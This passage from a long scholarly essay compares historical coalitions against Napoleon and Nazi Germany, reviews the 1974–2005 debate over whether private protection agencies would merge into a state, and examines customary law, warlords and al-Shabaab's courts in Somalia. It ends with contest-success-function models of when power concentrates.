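The contest for Poland also weakened the first coalition against revolutionary France. Prussia made peace with France in 1795, partly to free its troops for the east. By then France had introduced mass conscription, a more effective tax system and merit-based promotion for officers, reforms much like Qin's. Napoleon took power in 1799 and used the resources these reforms provided to defeat his opponents separately.

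Historians usually count seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. Russia left the second coalition before France defeated Austria. In 1805 Austria and Russia fought with British money while Prussia waited to see who would win, and Napoleon beat them at Austerlitz. Prussia went to war the following year and lost most of its army before Russian help could arrive. Russia became Napoleon's ally in 1807, and Austria lost another war in 1809. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men, Austria and Prussia sent him troops.

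The invasion destroyed most of that army. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria in August, and the coalition won at Leipzig in October. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed at Chaumont that each would keep 150,000 men in the field and that none would make a separate peace. Britain promised five million pounds for the year to the other three. The treaty addressed the two weaknesses of the earlier coalitions by sharing the cost of fighting and forbidding the separate deals that had let Napoleon fight his enemies one at a time.

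Some scholars conclude that Europe did not really balance against Napoleon until he had failed in Russia. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, disputes this. He treats the wars from 1792 to 1815 as one struggle in which Britain repeatedly built and paid for coalitions, and argues that states often joined France because it had threatened or defeated them. Austria, which had fought France four times by 1809, supports his argument, while Prussia's decade of neutrality and Russia's alliance with Napoleon support the first view. On either view, the powers had the resources to stop France from the beginning, but they took more than twenty years to do it, and several million people died.

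Hui compares Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia with Qin's invasion of Chu, each with 600,000 men. Qin raised its army entirely from its own population, whereas Napoleon's allies supplied half of his troops and other resources. He therefore could not treat defeated states as Qin had, and Prussia and Austria kept governments and armies that they could rebuild and turn against him. His revolutionary methods had also alarmed Europe much earlier than Qin's gradual expansion alarmed its neighbours. Other scholars attribute his defeat to overexpansion rather than to other states balancing against him. Hui replies that a ruler who wants to control everyone must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so Napoleon's overexpansion is hard to separate from the coalition against him.

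The coalition against Nazi Germany also formed late. Britain and France allowed Germany to take Austria and much of Czechoslovakia without a war. In August 1939 the Soviet Union, which might have joined them, signed a pact with Hitler instead, and the two partitioned Poland the next month. Britain and France declared war over Poland but could not save it. Denmark and Norway stayed neutral until Germany invaded them in 1940. The alliance that won the war came together only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States in December. Both countries were too large for Germany to absorb quickly, and the United States was beyond the reach of its army. The alliance's victory in 1945 ended Germany's attempt to dominate Europe and left Poland under Soviet control.

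## The argument over whether private enforcers merge into one, 1974 to 2005

Qin absorbed its rivals by conquest. From the 1970s, a small group of American philosophers and economists argued about whether private enforcers would also merge into one. Many of them were libertarians, who distrust state power. Some wanted to replace the state with protection agencies, firms that customers would pay to defend them, settle their disputes and punish people who wronged them. Since no country has had a full market in such firms, the group argued mainly about what the firms would have reason to do.

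### Nozick's three paths

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from Locke's account of life without government, where a victim may be too weak to punish the person who wronged him. Neighbours would first promise to help each other. But then everyone would always be on call, and a quarrelsome member could drag the rest into his fights. So they would pay specialists, who would want to find out which side was right before using force.

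Two agencies may disagree about a case, so that one tries to punish a man the other is defending. If they fight and one always wins, the loser's customers switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, customers move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they may agree to accept a third judge's rulings rather than keep fighting. Nozick concludes that in all three cases almost everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights.

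Nozick's main premise is that the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. The second-best protection agency is worth little to a customer whose opponent has hired the best, whereas the second-best bakery's bread still feeds people. Suppose 1,000 people have disputes with each other at random, and the agency with more customers always wins. If the agencies have 600 and 400 customers, a customer of the smaller one will lose about six in ten of his disputes to customers of the larger one. If 200 people switch to the larger agency, those who stay will lose about eight in ten. Each departure gives the rest a stronger reason to leave, which Nozick calls a "declining spiral".

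The spiral depends on the larger agency winning nearly every time. If it won only slightly more often, a smaller agency could keep its customers by charging less or treating them better. Icelandic evidence partly fits the premise. Some farmers moved to a chieftain who had just shown that he could kill his opponents, while others depended on whichever chieftain lived nearby.

Two agencies that agree on a third judge remain separate, because each keeps its own armed men and the judge's court cannot make either of them obey. Iceland's chieftains had an arrangement much like this for more than two centuries. Such an arrangement is a polycentric legal order, and a sovereign emerges from it only if the court acquires enough force of its own or one agency outgrows the others.

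Nozick accepts that even a dominant agency is not quite a state, because it protects only those who pay and seems to let others enforce their own rights. To get from the agency to a state, he argues on moral grounds that it may forbid outsiders to use risky private enforcement if it compensates them with protection (summarised in Powell and Stringham, 2009, *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*). That may make its monopoly legitimate, but it does not explain what would stop the agency from taking the monopoly without compensating outsiders.

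Nozick also assumes at first that the agencies act in good faith. Other agencies might unite against one that acted in bad faith, or people might boycott its customers. He doubts that a boycott would work, because customers could hide which agency they used and might gain more from its aggressive protection than they lost in trade. But he thinks an agency that openly robbed people would have a harder time than a state, since nobody would feel a duty to obey it.

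Some economists of the time expected government to begin with more force. Powell and Stringham report that Gordon Tullock thought those best at using force would overpower the weak and impose a government, although everyone might then gain from less fighting. J. Patrick Gunning imagined a pygmy and a giant who could not make contracts until a super-giant arrived to enforce them. The super-giant can make the giant keep an agreement with the pygmy, but neither of them can make the super-giant keep one.

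### How many agencies would be enough

Friedman had argued for competing agencies before Nozick's book came out, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). He reasoned that fighting is expensive, partly because an agency has to pay its men more if they are likely to be shot. Two agencies that expect repeated disputes would therefore do better to choose an arbitrator in advance. In Liberty Fund's *Anarchy and Violence* (2013), he added an important condition, that each agency should be able to make conflict costly for its opponent unless one of them has a large advantage.

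He did not expect such an advantage to develop, because he thought agencies would stop growing while still small. In Reason's *The Anarchist Reply*, he answered the claim that agencies would merge or conquer each other until one was left by arguing that, like other firms, they become less efficient beyond a certain size. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, he conceded that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might successfully conspire. If there were 10,000, he wrote, customers of any that began to act like a government could "hire someone else to protect them against their protectors". He guessed that the number would be closer to 10,000, because police forces seemed to work badly when they served as many as a million people. With 10,000 agencies, each would have had about 21,000 customers in 1973 America.

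Econlib quotes Friedman's passage and adds a reply from a student, who asked why states have existed for thousands of years if large protectors have so little advantage. One answer is that Friedman's figure concerns ordinary police work. A small firm may be best at patrolling streets and catching burglars, but winning a battle takes a larger force, and how large depends on the opponent. Agencies of the ideal size for police work would still have to combine if a neighbour built an army.

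No particular number of agencies guarantees a balance. Suppose all have equal force and the larger side wins. Any two of three agencies can take over, whereas a conspiracy among 10,000 needs 5,001 members, which is much harder to arrange. But resistance also takes numbers. If 2,000 agencies combine, at least 2,001 of the other 8,000 have to join forces to stop them, and most would rather leave it to someone else. The distribution of force matters more than the count. Three agencies with 40, 30 and 30 percent of the total can stay in balance if the smaller two can rely on each other. A hundred cannot if one of them has 55 percent. (The threshold is less sharp when the stronger side sometimes loses, as it does in most mathematical models of conflict.)

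The growth of royal justice in England shows how a protector for hire can become a sovereign. *Privately Produced Law* (Bell 1991) reports that Anglo-Saxon kings helped victims who were too weak to bring a stronger offender to court. The offender then paid the victim the usual compensation and paid the king a surcharge called *wite*. In the late ninth century King Alfred declared that anyone guilty of assault owed him *wite* for breaking his peace. He was too weak to collect it from everyone, but later kings were strong enough, especially after the Norman conquest of 1066. Royal courts could charge less than their rivals because taxes paid part of the cost. Eventually the kings took the fines for themselves and forbade victims to settle privately.

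The early part of the case supports Nozick's premise, because weak people bought help from the strongest protector they could find. It is weaker evidence on whether ordinary competition would have made him a monopolist. Bell, who favours private law, also attributes the growth of kings' power to the threat of Danish invasion and the Church's support. Friedman's customers could have hired someone else only if another protector had been able to stand up to the king. The nineteenth-century economist Gustave de Molinari had predicted that customers would revolt against a cartel of protectors, but Friedman himself, in an essay for Liberty Fund (2013), found this not entirely persuasive because many tyrannies were never overthrown.

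### Outlaws and honest rivals

Even if agencies stayed small and avoided fighting, they might take over together. The economist Tyler Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, argued that the cooperation that keeps peace between them would also let them form a cartel. He developed the argument two years later in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. Supermarket customers don't mind a price war between stores, but an agency's customers do mind if other agencies ignore its rulings, so the agency has to belong to a network whose members respect each other's rulings.

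Such a network must be able to punish an outlaw agency that rejects arbitration, either by refusing to deal with it or by attacking it. It can do the same to an honest newcomer that offers lower prices, or to a member that breaks an agreement to keep prices high. Cartels normally fail because outsiders enter the market and members cheat, but here neither newcomers nor cheating members could attract customers without the network's cooperation. The members could then divide the country into territories and begin collecting taxes. Cowen challenged his opponents by arguing that if punishing competitors is too costly, "punishing outlaws is too costly" as well.

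Friedman (1994) replied that nobody has to organise a punishment for outlaw agencies. An agency that settles every dispute by force has higher costs than one that arbitrates, so it loses customers and closes. If that is right, the network never needs the power of collective punishment that Cowen feared it would misuse. Friedman also thought that businessmen wanted power less than politicians did, and that there would be too many agencies for a conspiracy.

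Cowen answered that some outlaws might be popular. An agency could attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial, and market competition alone would not stop it from doing so. He saw little difference in temperament between businessmen and officials, and pointed out that businessmen would keep the profits of a successful coup. The number of agencies did not reassure him either, since the United States has many police forces but few courts of final appeal. If there were too many agencies for one network, he expected them to form small cartels, each a small government, which would probably merge over time.

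Cowen's example of a popular outlaw is hard for Friedman to dismiss, because Brodd-Helgi's growing following shows that people may choose a protector because he defends them whether or not they are in the right. Friedman's reply works best against an outlaw whose opponents can make each fight expensive. A much stronger agency may win so cheaply that it saves money by refusing arbitration.

### Agreements that members want to keep

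In his unpublished 1993 *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, Bryan Caplan argued that Cowen had treated two kinds of boycott as the same. People avoid a thief because he may rob them too. But refusing to deal with an honest firm that charges low prices means giving up a profitable deal to benefit its competitors. A network can therefore rely on its members to avoid outlaws, but has to force them to exclude honest rivals. Caplan thought protection networks would be too weak to do this, because most crime is local, agencies would seldom have disputes with firms in distant cities, and an expelled agency could still earn money from guarding and patrolling. He imagined perhaps ten to thirty weak networks, linked by contracts between pairs of them.

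Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, turned this into a general distinction between agreements that enforce themselves and those that do not. If two agencies have a dispute worth 50 and fighting would cost each of them 500, the one that loses in arbitration does better to accept the ruling. If several agencies agree to charge 200 for protection that costs them 80 per customer, an agency with 1,000 customers earns 120,000. If it secretly cuts its price to 180 and attracts another 1,000 customers, it earns 200,000. Each agency therefore wants to keep the arbitration agreement and break the price agreement, so a network of agencies could settle disputes peacefully without becoming a cartel.

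The arbitration half of this argument depends on the agencies being roughly equal. If the stronger one could win the fight while losing 20, it would gain 30 by ignoring a ruling worth 50, and the weaker one would have to give way. Caplan and Stringham's distinction is therefore a good answer to the fear that equals will collude, but not to Nozick's fear that one agency will outgrow the others.

Their evidence comes from industries where competitors have to cooperate. *Anarchy and the Law* (2007) reprinted the article, and *In Pre-Antitrust U.S. Banking, Networks (Clearinghouses) Arose* (2020) reproduces some of the examples. Visa and Mastercard were networks of thousands of banks that still competed for cardholders. In New England, the Suffolk Bank managed a club of banks that some members found high-handed. When a rival opened in 1858, many of the Suffolk's clients defected to it. Unlike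 a protection network, however, the Suffolk could not send armed men after them. The credit card companies also operated under antitrust law, and Caplan had acknowledged in 1993 that this might be why their members competed.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that fixing prices is harder than arranging arbitration, but denied that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. When two agencies clash over a customer's claim, each most wants to press its case while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. The two stable outcomes are that the victim's agency backs down or that the offender's does. Both are peaceful, but only the second is just, and the stronger agency will probably get its way. An agency that always backs down will also lose its customers, so Nozick's spiral occurs even without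 battles.

An arbitrator can improve on this by telling the agencies which of them should back down in each case. For that, the network has to decide who belongs to it, who may judge, which rules apply and when to expel a member. Cowen and Sutter argue that a network this organised can also keep out a new firm, which they call Young Guns. It can forbid members to arbitrate with Young Guns and stop hiring any judge who hears the firm's cases. Young Guns then has to fight or back down in every dispute. Unlike a member of a price cartel, an agency may gain little by dealing separately with the newcomer, because its own customers might leave for an agency that takes a harder line.

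They give the example of American college sports. Colleges founded what became the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. Because members already relied on the association for rules and schedules, it could later make them limit what they paid athletes. In 1952 it adopted penalties for colleges that broke the limit. A rival association existed but did not prevent this.

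Medieval merchants are a closer parallel, and most of the evidence about them favours Cowen and Sutter. According to Caplan and Stringham, merchants should have wanted to avoid a city that robbed them. But some Hanseatic towns broke the embargoes against Flanders, so punishment was not reliably self-enforcing, and the Hansa later excluded honest competitors. Caplan and Stringham can fairly reply that expulsion from the Hansa did Bremen little harm. However, Bremen's merchants could still trade with others, which would be harder for customers of an agency that every local protector refused to recognise.

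Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers and with Caplan that networks might be weak, but thought the danger of collusion was serious enough to deter most people from fully private law. He proposed letting private firms make and enforce law while a central government defended the country and broke up cartels. That government would need enough force to defeat all the firms combined, so Hanson's proposal avoids a cartel by accepting a sovereign. He relied on public opinion to keep the government within its limits.

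### Unnecessary but inevitable

The economist Randall Holcombe made the pessimistic case differently in *Government: Unnecessary but Inevitable* (2004). He was willing to suppose that private firms could provide everything people want from a government, including law. But in his view, governments arose because people with superior force could make others pay, not because people needed them, and a society without a government would attract such predators from inside or outside. He concluded that its members would do better to set up a limited government of their own before someone imposed a worse one.

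Peter Leeson and Edward Stringham replied to Holcombe in *Is Government Inevitable?* (2005), which appears with his essay in *Anarchy and the Law*. They pointed to societies that had lasted for long periods without a state, and they questioned his remedy. It is unclear how people too weak to keep out a predatory government could keep the one they create from becoming predatory, and people strong enough to restrain their government may also be strong enough to do without one.

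The second point is stronger, although restraining a government may be easier than defeating an invader, because officials and soldiers depend on the cooperation of the people they govern. The historical point depends on what counts as having no government. Leeson argued in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound that most of the world has lacked effective government for most of its history, and noted that England had no professional police force to protect property until the nineteenth century. But England had a king, and a lord who rebelled could expect to face the king's army. Leeson's other example, the absence of any authority above states, fits much better, but it is less encouraging because one state has often come to dominate its region.

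Holcombe's claim is difficult to disprove because it sets no time limit, so both sides can cite Iceland. Cowen and Sutter take the presence of governments all over the world as evidence that anarchy leads to government. This is good evidence that stateless societies have seldom held out against states, but weaker evidence that private enforcers merge when left alone, because a neighbour's army could have conquered them whether or not they were merging.

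### Who counts as a wrongdoer

Most participants in this debate assume that people can tell an outlaw from an honest rival. Hadfield and Weingast made that judgment the centre of their theory. In their model, two buyers can deter a cheating seller only by acting together. But people's ideas about what is wrong often conflict in hard cases, so even a buyer who is sure that a seller cheated does not know whether others agree. A public institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not lets scattered enforcers punish the same person at the same time.

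This differs from the judge's role in Milgrom and colleagues' model of the Champagne fairs. That judge settles disputes and keeps a record of past trades, so merchants do not have to know each other's histories, according to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025). Hadfield and Weingast's institution is useful even when everyone knows what happened, because they may still disagree about whether it was wrong.

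Suppose the farmer's rich neighbour says he took the cattle as payment for a debt. Fifteen households with three men each consider the case separately, and each household has a 70 percent chance of deciding that it was theft. It takes at least eleven households to outnumber the neighbour and his thirty followers. The chance that eleven or more will agree is about one in two, and a household that foresees this may stay at home even if it is certain the farmer is in the right. If all fifteen accept the ruling of a local court, they no longer have to guess whether enough of the others will agree.

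Households will help enforce the court's rulings only if they expect those rulings to protect them often enough to make helping others worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast therefore want rules that are general, stable, public and open to everyone's complaints. A court that always favoured the rich would lose the help of households it needed. The same requirements would make it harder for a network to exclude Young Guns, because the network would have to explain publicly which rule the firm had broken. The established agencies could still exclude the firm by writing a rule that suited them all.

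The theory explains how people who could defeat a wrongdoer come to act together, but not what happens when they could not defeat him. If the neighbour hires twenty more men, he has fifty-one, while the fifteen households have forty-five. The households may all agree that he is a thief, know that the others agree and still have good reason to stay at home. They could still hurt him by refusing to bring in his harvest, but only if he cannot find other workers or force the households to do it. He could also stop the court from meeting, as Guðmundr did when he abolished the assembly in Eyjafjörðr.

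## Customary law and armed factions in Somalia since 1991

The Somali state collapsed in January 1991, when armed movements from several clans drove out Siad Barre, a general who had ruled as a dictator for 21 years. No successor gained control of the whole country. Most Somalis settled their disputes as they had before colonial powers arrived, through clan elders and an unwritten customary law called *xeer*. Economists who thought people could manage without a state soon treated Somalia as a modern test of that view. It is a harsher test than Iceland because Somalia's factions had modern weapons and foreign backers.

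### How customary law works

Every Somali is born into a clan, which divides into sub-clans and then into ever smaller groups of kin. The smallest is the *diya* group, a set of families that pay and receive compensation together. *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (Le Sage, 2005) describes the usual terms. A group whose member kills a man owes 100 camels, and one whose member kills a woman owes 50. For a man's death, the killer's group immediately gives about a dozen camels to the victim's household and about two dozen to the closest relatives, then pays the rest over time to the victim's wider diya group. Physical injuries have a separate scale of about twelve grades, from torn clothing to the loss of a limb.

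After an offence, elders visit the other side to prevent revenge and arrange a hearing, usually under a tree. The judges are elders from both clans and sometimes from a neutral third clan. Close relatives of the parties and anyone with a grudge against them may not sit as judges, and women may neither judge nor plead. Most clans choose mediation over a strict ruling. The victim's side gets less in mediation, but the offender's side is more likely to pay promptly because it has agreed to the sum. A party that rejects a decision can ask for "another tree", up to three hearings in total.

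Joint payment gives people a reason to control their own relatives. If a man from a diya group of 200 households kills someone from another clan, each household owes half a camel on average. If the group refuses to pay, the victim's kin may kill the killer or any of his relatives. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh (2008), in *Somalia after state collapse*, explain that a family can publicly disown a man who keeps causing trouble, which makes him an outlaw unless another group takes him in. Joint payment eases the second-order free-rider problem, because the people best placed to restrain an offender also lose most if they do nothing. It does not solve the problem, because members sometimes refuse to contribute and a group can split after too many payments.

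### When the other side is stronger

The arrangement works only if the offender's group fears the consequences of not paying. Clans of similar strength expect revenge from each other, so rulings between them usually hold. A much stronger clan can refuse to pay, and nobody can force it to. According to Le Sage, elders have always considered the clans' relative strength because they need a settlement that people will carry out. In Somalia, the farmer with the stolen cattle would have his whole diya group behind him instead of only two sons. But if his neighbour's clan were ten times as large, the elders might have to settle for whatever that clan was willing to give.

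A case from Mogadishu shows how a stronger clan could get its way even in court. A doctor from the Sheikhal, a weaker sub-clan, removed a woman's uterus to save her life, with her family's formal permission. When her relatives realized she could have no more children, they took him to an Islamic court that drew its authority from their more powerful clan. The court found that he had done his duty. The clan rejected the decision, so the court summoned him again and fined him $2,000. He paid because he feared the clan's militia might otherwise kill him.

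Minorities of Bantu and Arab origin, who had few armed kin to call on, were worse off. Much of the fighting after 1991 took place on the land of the farming peoples along the southern rivers, many of them Bantu, and rival warlords seized their property. Powell and colleagues point out that this continued an old pattern, since Barre's government had also taken these farmers' land for state irrigation schemes and for its friends.

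In theory, members of weaker groups could join a stronger one. People in the south change clans easily, and some clans there have more adopted members than born ones. This resembles the Icelandic farmer's right to change chieftain, except that a whole group has to accept the newcomer. Many Somalis regarded Bantu people as inferior, which presumably made it harder for the Bantu to find a group that would protect them as equals.

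### From warlords to the Islamic Courts, 1991 to 2006

The clans that overthrew Barre had formed a balancing coalition, but it broke up as soon as it won, and its leaders fought each other for control of the state. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) reports that war and drought killed about 300,000 people in the year after the government collapsed. Foreign troops arrived in 1992 and left in 1995 without establishing a government, and the fighting then became more local.

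Menkhaus (2007), in *Governance without Government in Somalia*, attributes part of this change to a shift "from warlord to landlord". Men who had acquired property and businesses wanted order so that their assets would be safe, but they did not necessarily want a state, and they had reason to be wary of one. In an earlier article that Powell and colleagues quote, Menkhaus wrote that Somalis expected any group that captured the government to use it to take resources from the others.

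Traders wanted safer roads and lower bills for private guards. In several towns they joined clan elders and faction leaders in setting up sharia courts, each with its own militia and jail. One of the first opened in north Mogadishu in 1994, backed by the local faction leader, Ali Mahdi. In two years it decided 6,000 criminal and 2,000 civil cases, and ordered executions and amputations. The area became safer. But the court's chairman, Sheikh Ali Dhere, wanted an Islamic state, and he was becoming financially independent. In 1996 Ali Mahdi ordered him to resign. When he refused, Ali Mahdi had militia close the court by force, and street violence increased again.

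Most of the later courts depended on a single clan, which could recall its gunmen at any time, so they rarely judged disputes between clans. In 2004 some of them formed a coalition, the Islamic Courts Union. Kluijver (2025) writes in *Al Shabaab Governance* that businessmen whose trade crossed clan lines had supported the Mogadishu courts. The United States and Ethiopia, alarmed by the Islamists among the courts' leaders, funded an alliance of warlords to oppose the courts. Early in 2006 the courts' fighters, led by a group of young militants called al-Shabaab ("the youth"), crushed that alliance. The courts then governed Mogadishu and much of the south for several months, and people could move around more safely than at any time since 1991. In December Ethiopia invaded with tacit American support and installed a transitional government that diplomats had helped set up in Kenya.

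Separate enforcers had thus begun to merge into one, as Nozick and Cowen thought they would. But the courts are an imperfect test of these theories, because foreign-funded warlords had given the courts an urgent reason to unite. Ethiopia also removed the courts from power before anyone could see whether their rule would last.

### How Somaliland built a state

In the north-west, which Britain had once ruled, clan leaders declared an independent Somaliland in 1991. Clan representatives met in the town of Borama in 1993 and agreed on the structure of a state. They had to follow their communities' instructions and decide by consensus. This was slow, but it prevented larger clans from outvoting smaller ones and gave clans a say in how the new state would share power.

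Several things probably made this easier than in the south. Britain had governed indirectly and left most disputes to the elders, whereas many Italians settled in the south. Powell and colleagues add that the northern clans were less hierarchical and had resisted Barre's attempts to control them. Reno, in *Somalia And Survival In The Shadow Of The Global Economy*, also stresses local leaders' earlier ties to the central government and their ability to control or resist outsiders.

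Somaliland's government remained small. In 2005 it raised $24.7 million in taxes and spent about 36 percent of its budget on security. Elders still settled most disputes under xeer, and politicians, rich people and influential clans interfered with the formal courts. Leeson and Powell et al. therefore both treat Somaliland as close to stateless. That is a fair description of its everyday law, but including Somaliland makes the record of statelessness look better, because clans there had agreed to build a government and al-Shabaab controls no territory in the region.

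### Were Somalis better off?

Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures in 2000–2005. Fourteen improved, two got worse and one, access to water, stayed the same. The remaining measure, income per person, fell from $836 to $600, but he counts the change as unclear because he thinks official figures exaggerated income under Barre.

| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
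|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |

Powell and colleagues compared Somalia with 41 other countries in sub-Saharan Africa on 13 measures. Between 1990 and 2005, Somalia rose from 37th to 18th in life expectancy and from 29th to 8th in telephone lines, but fell from 32nd to 38th in infant mortality. They also compared it with five countries that had been at war at about the same time but had kept their governments. Somalia improved more than their average on five of seven measures.

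One objection is that almost anything would have been an improvement on Barre. His government spent about 90 percent of its recurrent budget on the military and administration, and civil war had already broken out in the north in 1988. Leeson accepts that his results do not show that Somalia is better off stateless than it would be under every possible government. The comparison also omits the worst years of the war, and with them most of the harm done in the transition from Barre's government to statelessness.

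Changes in money from abroad also make Somalia's record harder to interpret. Foreign aid fell from 58 percent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 9 percent. Leeson blames this for the decline in schooling, which aid had almost entirely financed. Remittances of between $500 million and $1 billion a year, on the other hand, may explain some of Somalia's improvement. Leeson replies that they could grow partly because Barre's restrictions on them had disappeared. Powell and colleagues reply that Nigeria, Senegal, Sudan and Uganda also received large remittances but improved less on most measures. That comparison is rough, since Nigeria had more than ten times as many people as Somalia.

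The data are also poor. Leeson's figures show the share of babies with low birth weight falling from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, which would be far below the rate in any rich country. He finds that infant mortality fell by 24 percent, while Powell and colleagues find no change since 1990.

Evidence from the cattle trade is more convincing and bears directly on law enforcement. At Garissa, a Kenyan market near the border, annual cattle sales rose from under 25,000 animals in 1989 to over 100,000 in 1998. Brokers there guaranteed that animals were not stolen and were liable for any that were. Their fees were the same in 1998 as in 1988, so theft had probably not become much more common. Herders and traders could evidently enforce property rights well enough to expand a large business. The riverine farmers who lost their land to warlords are easy to miss in such figures, as in national averages.

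Leeson argues that attempts to restore a government caused the three worst disruptions of the relative peace, because each faction feared that another would capture the state. Menkhaus agrees that state-builders tended to overlook existing local arrangements. He sees both possibilities and considerable problems in a "mediated state", in which a weak government works through local authorities instead of replacing them. Somaliland suggests that clans do not have to fight over a new government if they first settle how to share power.

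### Al-Shabaab's courts

Ethiopia's invasion broke up the Islamic Courts but strengthened al-Shabaab, which won support by fighting the foreign troops. African Union forces drove al-Shabaab from Mogadishu in 2011, and a federal government took office there the next year, but al-Shabaab kept much of the countryside. Kluijver cites estimates that the group has only 5,000 to 12,000 fighters, compared with 32,000 in the national army, but collects about $160 million a year in taxes. In a 2020 survey, 44 of 50 businesses in government-held cities said they paid al-Shabaab.

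When al-Shabaab takes over an area, it summons the elders and tells them that sharia, as its own courts interpret it, now stands above xeer. Elders may still settle clan disputes, but if they fail, they must hand over the troublemakers for trial as individuals. Elders who refuse risk prison, and those who work with the government risk death. Al-Shabaab rotates its judges and usually keeps their clans secret. A person from a weak clan may therefore get a ruling against someone from a strong one, and al-Shabaab is strong enough to enforce it.

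Kluijver, who interviewed 70 people between 2019 and 2022, finds that Somalis nearly always prefer al-Shabaab's courts to the government's, although few want the group to rule them. Al-Shabaab's promise to put sharia above clan attracts recruits from minority groups, but he notes reports that it too discriminates against Bantu people. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Common Analysis* (2025) is much more critical of the courts, reporting that they allow no lawyers or appeals and often decide arbitrarily. Both accounts can be true if people are choosing between a rough judgment that al-Shabaab will enforce and an official one that depends on bribes.

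The courts offer little protection against al-Shabaab itself. Garowe Online's *Clan pays $108,000 as compensation for deaths of militants in Somalia* reports that elders of one clan paid al-Shabaab $54,000 for each of two dead fighters. Al-Shabaab's own courts usually decide such matters, so the injured party is also the judge. The clan's payment is also hard to reconcile with Kluijver's view that al-Shabaab has replaced collective with individual responsibility.

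Demand for al-Shabaab's courts seems to be growing again. Kaab TV's *Evictions and Corruption Drive Mogadishu Residents Into Al-Shabaab’s Parallel Court System* reports that attendance fell between 2022 and 2024, when government offensives led the group to close courts, but has since risen. Many of the new cases concern land or evictions by the authorities, and even some clan elders have brought complaints. Customary justice also leaves some of its users dissatisfied. For *The Limitations of Xeer and Community-Based Reconciliation in Jowhar*, the Life & Peace Institute consulted 34 people in Jowhar and Mogadishu. Elders emphasised peace between communities, while victims tended to want the individual offender held to account.

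Al-Shabaab has also gained ground. According to African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority* (2026), an offensive that began in February 2025 recovered territory the group had last held in 2019 and brought its checkpoints to the outskirts of the capital. Inside its territory, al-Shabaab punishes people even for owning an unregistered weapon. It is close to being a sovereign for those who live there, though its enemies can still attack it from outside.

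### Guns, sponsors and kin

Money is much easier to turn into force when a few well-armed men can control a district, as they could in Somalia. Icelandic lords needed many farmers to fight for them, whereas a Somali faction could pay gunmen with road tolls or merchants' contributions. People with neither money nor armed relatives had little they could withhold from the faction.

Outside sponsors also kept local contests from being settled. Iceland's last chieftains turned to one king, who eventually absorbed the country, but Somali factions had several possible backers, none of which took over all of Somalia. American and Ethiopian money helped the warlords fight the courts, and when the courts won anyway, an Ethiopian army reversed the result. Clans could not rely on a local balance of power if the losing side could bring in a much stronger ally from abroad.

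In Iceland, a weak person could transfer his claim to a stronger man outside his family, but a Somali normally had to rely on his own group, so his chance of a remedy depended on how many armed relatives he had. If he had too few, he could seek adoption by a larger clan or take his case to al-Shabaab, but either way he needed the favour of a protector he could not punish.

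## Mathematical models of when power concentrates, 1995 to 2025

A Somali clan ten times as large as its opponent could usually ignore a ruling, because both sides knew which of them would win a fight. A strong party has more reason to settle when the outcome is less certain. Economists describe this uncertainty with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's force into its chance of winning, or into its share of whatever the two sides are fighting over. In the ratio form, a side with force F₁ against F₂ gets

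F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how much an advantage in force raises a side's chance or share of victory. If m is 0, force makes no difference and each side gets half. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as Nozick's spiral requires. The table gives the stronger side's share for a two-to-one advantage and for the dispute over the farmer's cattle.

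| Decisiveness | Two against one | Neighbour's 31 men against the farmer's 3 | Fifteen households' 45 men against the neighbour's 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 59% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% | 75% |

When decisiveness is 0.5, the farmer and his sons can expect to keep about a quarter of what is at stake. When it is 3, they can expect to keep almost nothing, but the fifteen households do much better if they act together. High decisiveness therefore hurts a victim who acts alone but helps a coalition that outnumbers the offender.

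### When winning makes a party stronger

The table covers a single fight. If the winner can use its gains in the next fight, a small lead may grow or disappear over time. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when several parties can continue to coexist under these conditions. By anarchy he meant a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Unlike the Icelanders, his parties have no courts or shared rules. Each divides its resources between producing and fighting.

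Hirshleifer concluded that such an anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every party has enough income to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to what he called "amorphy", a condition without stable holdings.

A simplified calculation shows why decisiveness (m) matters. Two parties share 100 units of land and spend the same fraction of their income on fighters. They fight every year and redivide the land according to the ratio form. One party starts with 60 units. If m is 0.5, it has 55 units after the first year, then 53, then 51, so the two become nearly equal. If m is 1, it keeps 60. If m is 2, it has 69 units after the first year, then 84, then 96. Each fight raises the ratio between the two holdings to the power m, which shrinks the gap when m is below 1 and widens it when m is above 1.

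The calculation assumes that revenue from conquered land can fund fighters as readily as revenue from land a party already held. This was roughly true for Qin but much less true for the French and Habsburg kings, so any lead they gained would have grown more slowly even if battles were just as decisive.

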